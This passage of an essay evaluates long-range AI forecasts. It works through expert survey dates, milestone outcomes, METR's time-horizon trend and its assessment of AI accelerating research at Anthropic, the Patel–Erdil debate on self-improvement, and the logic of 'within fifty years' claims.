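| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the last two columns is at least 69 years in every survey, so a change of wording moved the date by more than Horvitz's fifty years. The gap ought to be close to zero, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could do every job. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption by employers does not explain the difference. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a surgeon or a judge and find it hard to imagine a machine replacing them, while people asked about tasks picture something smaller.

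The date for tasks also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so the researchers had good reason to reconsider. But if one year of news can change the date that much, the earlier date was not very reliable. The low response rates are a smaller problem, though people who find the subject exciting may have been more willing to reply.

Questions about when machines will manage single tasks, or milestones, are easier to score. One milestone in the 2016 survey was machine translation about as good as that of an amateur fluent in both languages, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. The 2023 survey added solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's prize problems.

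| Milestone | Survey | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not met |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Met, roughly on time |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students | 2016 | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and also choose which to prove | 2016 | 2060 | Proofs yes, choice of theorems doubtful |
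| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Met in 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met in 2026 |

Only the forecasts for laundry and translation have come due. The 2016 survey clearly succeeded on translation, partly because its standard was well below the professional one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student got 90. The famous problem took about three years instead of the forecast 27, a ratio of 0.1. Forecasters had expected too much too soon for decades, but the people who knew the field best greatly underestimated how fast it would move in mathematics.

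A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. A median 27 years away still leaves some chance that the event will happen in the next few years, so one early arrival would not discredit the forecasts. Several early arrivals are stronger evidence of error, though the three in mathematics probably had much the same cause and so count for less than three separate mistakes. The table is also biased towards early arrivals, because a milestone with a median date of 2045 cannot yet be late.

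Forecasts in later surveys were closer, but still too late. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, began repeatedly surveying a panel of several hundred experts. It asked them when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Institute's problems. The median expert put the chance at about 60% by 2040 and thought it unlikely by 2030. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed that November.

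The institute had also worked with the evaluator METR on a pilot survey about what would happen if AI made AI research much faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes how the organisers tried to define a threefold acceleration precisely, by how quickly "effective compute" grows. They still found signs in the written answers that some participants had understood the idea differently. Fifty years after Sackman's complaint, careful organisers with expert respondents had not entirely eliminated vague questions.

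### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also avoid asking for opinions and measure how fast something has been changing. Extrapolation means assuming that it will go on changing in the same way. The best-known AI trend is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon now is h₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is

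h = h₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at the MIT research centre CBMM, used that rate to predict that by early 2027 a model would manage a full day's intellectual work half the time.

The answer is very sensitive to d. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's January 2026 update put recent growth much higher, at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In February 2025 the horizon was about an hour, so it has to double 7.4 times to reach a working month, or 167 hours. It would get there in mid-2029 at the old rate and in spring 2027 at the new one. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for one kind of training and would soon be unable to keep increasing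 it as fast.

If the horizon kept doubling every seven months for fifty years, it would double almost 86 times, growing from one hour to about 6 × 10²⁵ hours, far more than the roughly 10¹⁴ hours the universe has existed. The trend must bend or lose its meaning long before then, but the data don't show when.

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. For AI this includes spending on chips, which cannot keep growing much faster than the economy for fifty years. Extrapolation also assumes that the measure will still work. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon master each AI test and researchers replace it with a harder one, so there is no continuous record to extend. METR got a common scale for easy and hard tests by timing people on the same tasks. But even after its update, METR (2026) wrote that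 its collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

Forecasters must also choose a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits eight curves, ranging from steady progress to much faster growth, to the same records of past scores. It prepares the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can be mistaken for faster progress. Two curves that fit the past almost equally well can give dates years apart for when a machine will reach some level, and the gap grows the further one extends them.

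Even a good trend can mislead forecasters, as translation shows. Someone in 2006 could have extrapolated from the improving scores of statistical systems, but could not have foreseen from those scores the neural networks that replaced the systems ten years later, or the language models that followed. Horvitz was right to expect much better translation by 2056, but he could not have learned from any trend line in 2006 that it would come within twenty years.

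### When AI speeds up AI research

A steady trend in AI depends on people continuing to do research at about the usual pace. If AI does part of the research, each improvement can help produce the next, and the old trend becomes a poor guide. From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, and Zvi quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

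METR interviewed about 15 key staff and had access to internal surveys, figures on computing power and scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The firmest estimate is that an index combining many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

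METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Most of that came from researchers using AI as an assistant rather than from AI working by itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, which is reasonable given the programmers who felt faster while working more slowly.

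The doubling is also uncertain. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

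The effect on a fifty-year date is large even if we take the estimate at face value. Suppose a result needs fifty years of progress at the old rate, and research now runs twice as fast.

| What happens to the speed of research | Years until the result |
|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate at once | 50 |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 25 |
| Doubles again every year | 4.2 |

The last figure comes from adding up progress as the speed grows. After t years, the total equals 2 × (2^t − 1) ÷ 0.693 years of progress at the old speed, which reaches 50 when t is about 4.2. The speed has to double every year for only about four years, not indefinitely. METR saw no sign of anything that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, a short part of any of these periods, though its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

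The calculation applies to progress that consists of well-specified work on computers, but not to drug trials, where researchers still have to wait for patients.

### Patel and Erdil

Several people brought their forecasts forward in the autumn of 2026. According to a 2025 episode page of Limitless Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested a 60% chance by 2040 of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel wrote that earlier that year, the estimate for superintelligence would probably have been at least most of a decade.

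Patel relies partly on METR and partly on the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. But Patel argues mainly by comparing AI research with mathematics, where models went from failing at school competitions to solving famous problems in about two years. They did so by trying ideas persistently and connecting results from different areas. AI research also has many problems with a clear score, such as how to train a model more cheaply, and companies care only whether a method works.

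The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but thinks it matters less in AI research, which has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. His reply is reasonable for improvements to existing methods, but weaker if progress needs another idea as different as the transformer was. Patel argues that researchers could have put the transformer together two years earlier from ideas they already had, but that is much easier to see in hindsight.

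Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance of an explosive speed-up over the next three years at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the discussion, put that chance above 50%.

They disagree mainly about whether better AI can go on improving itself without more chips or more real-world data. Suppose one doubling in the quality of AI software helps researchers enough to produce r further doublings, each of which produces r more. If r is less than 1, the process runs down:

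total doublings = 1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, the total is five doublings, a 32-fold improvement. With r = 0.9, it is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and improvement continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. No one has measured r well enough to tell 0.8 from 0.9. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect an improvement of many powers of ten, and I think he is right, based on the public evidence. METR has shown that AI is speeding up research, which is compatible with any of these values.

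Nathan Lambert, who also works on language models, expects that within a few years models will outdo people at the engineering needed to run large experiments (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). That would make experiments much easier, but Lambert does not think it would produce a dramatically different kind of model.

The 2030 and 2040 forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Patel's date is for AI that equals the best experts, and Erdil's is for automating all work, which presumably includes jobs like plumbing. Erdil doesn't expect robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027, five years after the date in the 2016 survey. Still, if either forecaster is roughly right, much of what Horvitz forecast should happen well before his 2056 deadline.

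Horvitz had none of this evidence in 2006, so neither forecast can show that he had good grounds for his own. Patel's dates also moved by years within a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of such revisions, Zvi warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen. A forecaster's date can keep moving even when there are good reasons for every revision.

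### What "within fifty years" commits a forecaster to

All this uncertainty does less damage to Horvitz than one might expect, because he wrote that intelligent systems would help people "within fifty years". A forecast that something will happen *in* 2056 fails if it happens in 2030, while a forecast that it will happen *by* 2056 has already succeeded. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, its chance of happening within n years is

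1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that in each year from 2007 onwards, the event has a 3% chance of happening if it hasn't already. It then has a 78% chance of happening by the end of 2056, but only a 0.7% chance of happening in 2056 and about a 7% chance of happening between 2051 and 2061. Horvitz could therefore be fairly confident of his claim while having almost no idea of the date.

Some of the older forecasts would also have been right with a longer deadline. If Simon and Newell had written "fifty years" instead of "ten", they would have been right about chess, which took 40 years, and about the theorem if EQP's proof counts. If a machine had to find the theorem as well as prove it, even fifty years would have been too short. The machine translation that the RAND panel forecast took 33 years if Babel Fish is good enough, and about 61 if it had to match professional translators. A fifty-year deadline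 therefore protects a forecaster against a fairly large error in timing, but not if judges read the forecast strictly.

The forecast is so safe that it is not very useful. Someone who expected good machine translation in 2010 and someone who expected it in 2055 could both have agreed with Horvitz's text. A student deciding in 2006 whether to train as a translator needed to know which was right, because 2010 would fall at the start of their career and 2055 after its end. Horvitz's mid-century deadline for breakthroughs is only slightly more informative.

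"Within" forecasts also look better than they should when people judge them before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster makes ten such claims in 2006, and six will come true by 2056. If three have come true by 2026, the score so far is three successes and no failures, because the four failures can't be counted until 2056. A fair interim score requires knowing how many claims should have come true by now, and Horvitz gave no intermediate dates.

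### How little one success shows

It is tempting to conclude from a fulfilled forecast that its author knew how to forecast. Bayes' rule shows how far that is justified. Suppose half of all forecasters have a sound method, and the other half are enthusiasts who expect computers to do everything eventually. Suppose also that 80% of the fifty-year claims made by the first group come true, and 60% of those made by the enthusiasts, because fifty years is a long time and computers keep improving. If one claim comes true, the chance that its author has a sound method is

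(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The success has raised the chance that the author is a sound forecaster only from 50% to 57%. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both kinds of forecaster are likely to be right. We would learn more from a bolder claim, such as one that named a five-year period. If sound forecasters get such claims right 30% of the time and enthusiasts 10%, a success would raise the chance from 50% to 75%.

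Each additional forecast adds only a little evidence that a forecaster's method is sound. If an author makes ten fifty-year claims and eight come true, the chance that their method is sound rises to 71%, provided the claims are independent. Horvitz's claims are not independent, because language models are behind most of the recent progress in assistance and translation and much of the progress in discovery. One development that he did not name could therefore make several of his claims come true together.

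Horvitz gave no probabilities, so the calculation had to assume how often a sound method is right. Probabilities would have made each claim more informative.

With the invented numbers above, a failed forecast would be more informative than a successful one. It would lower the chance that the author had a sound method from 50% to 33%, because sound forecasters fail half as often as enthusiasts. But a claim about 2056 cannot fail before that year, and Horvitz will be in his late nineties by then.
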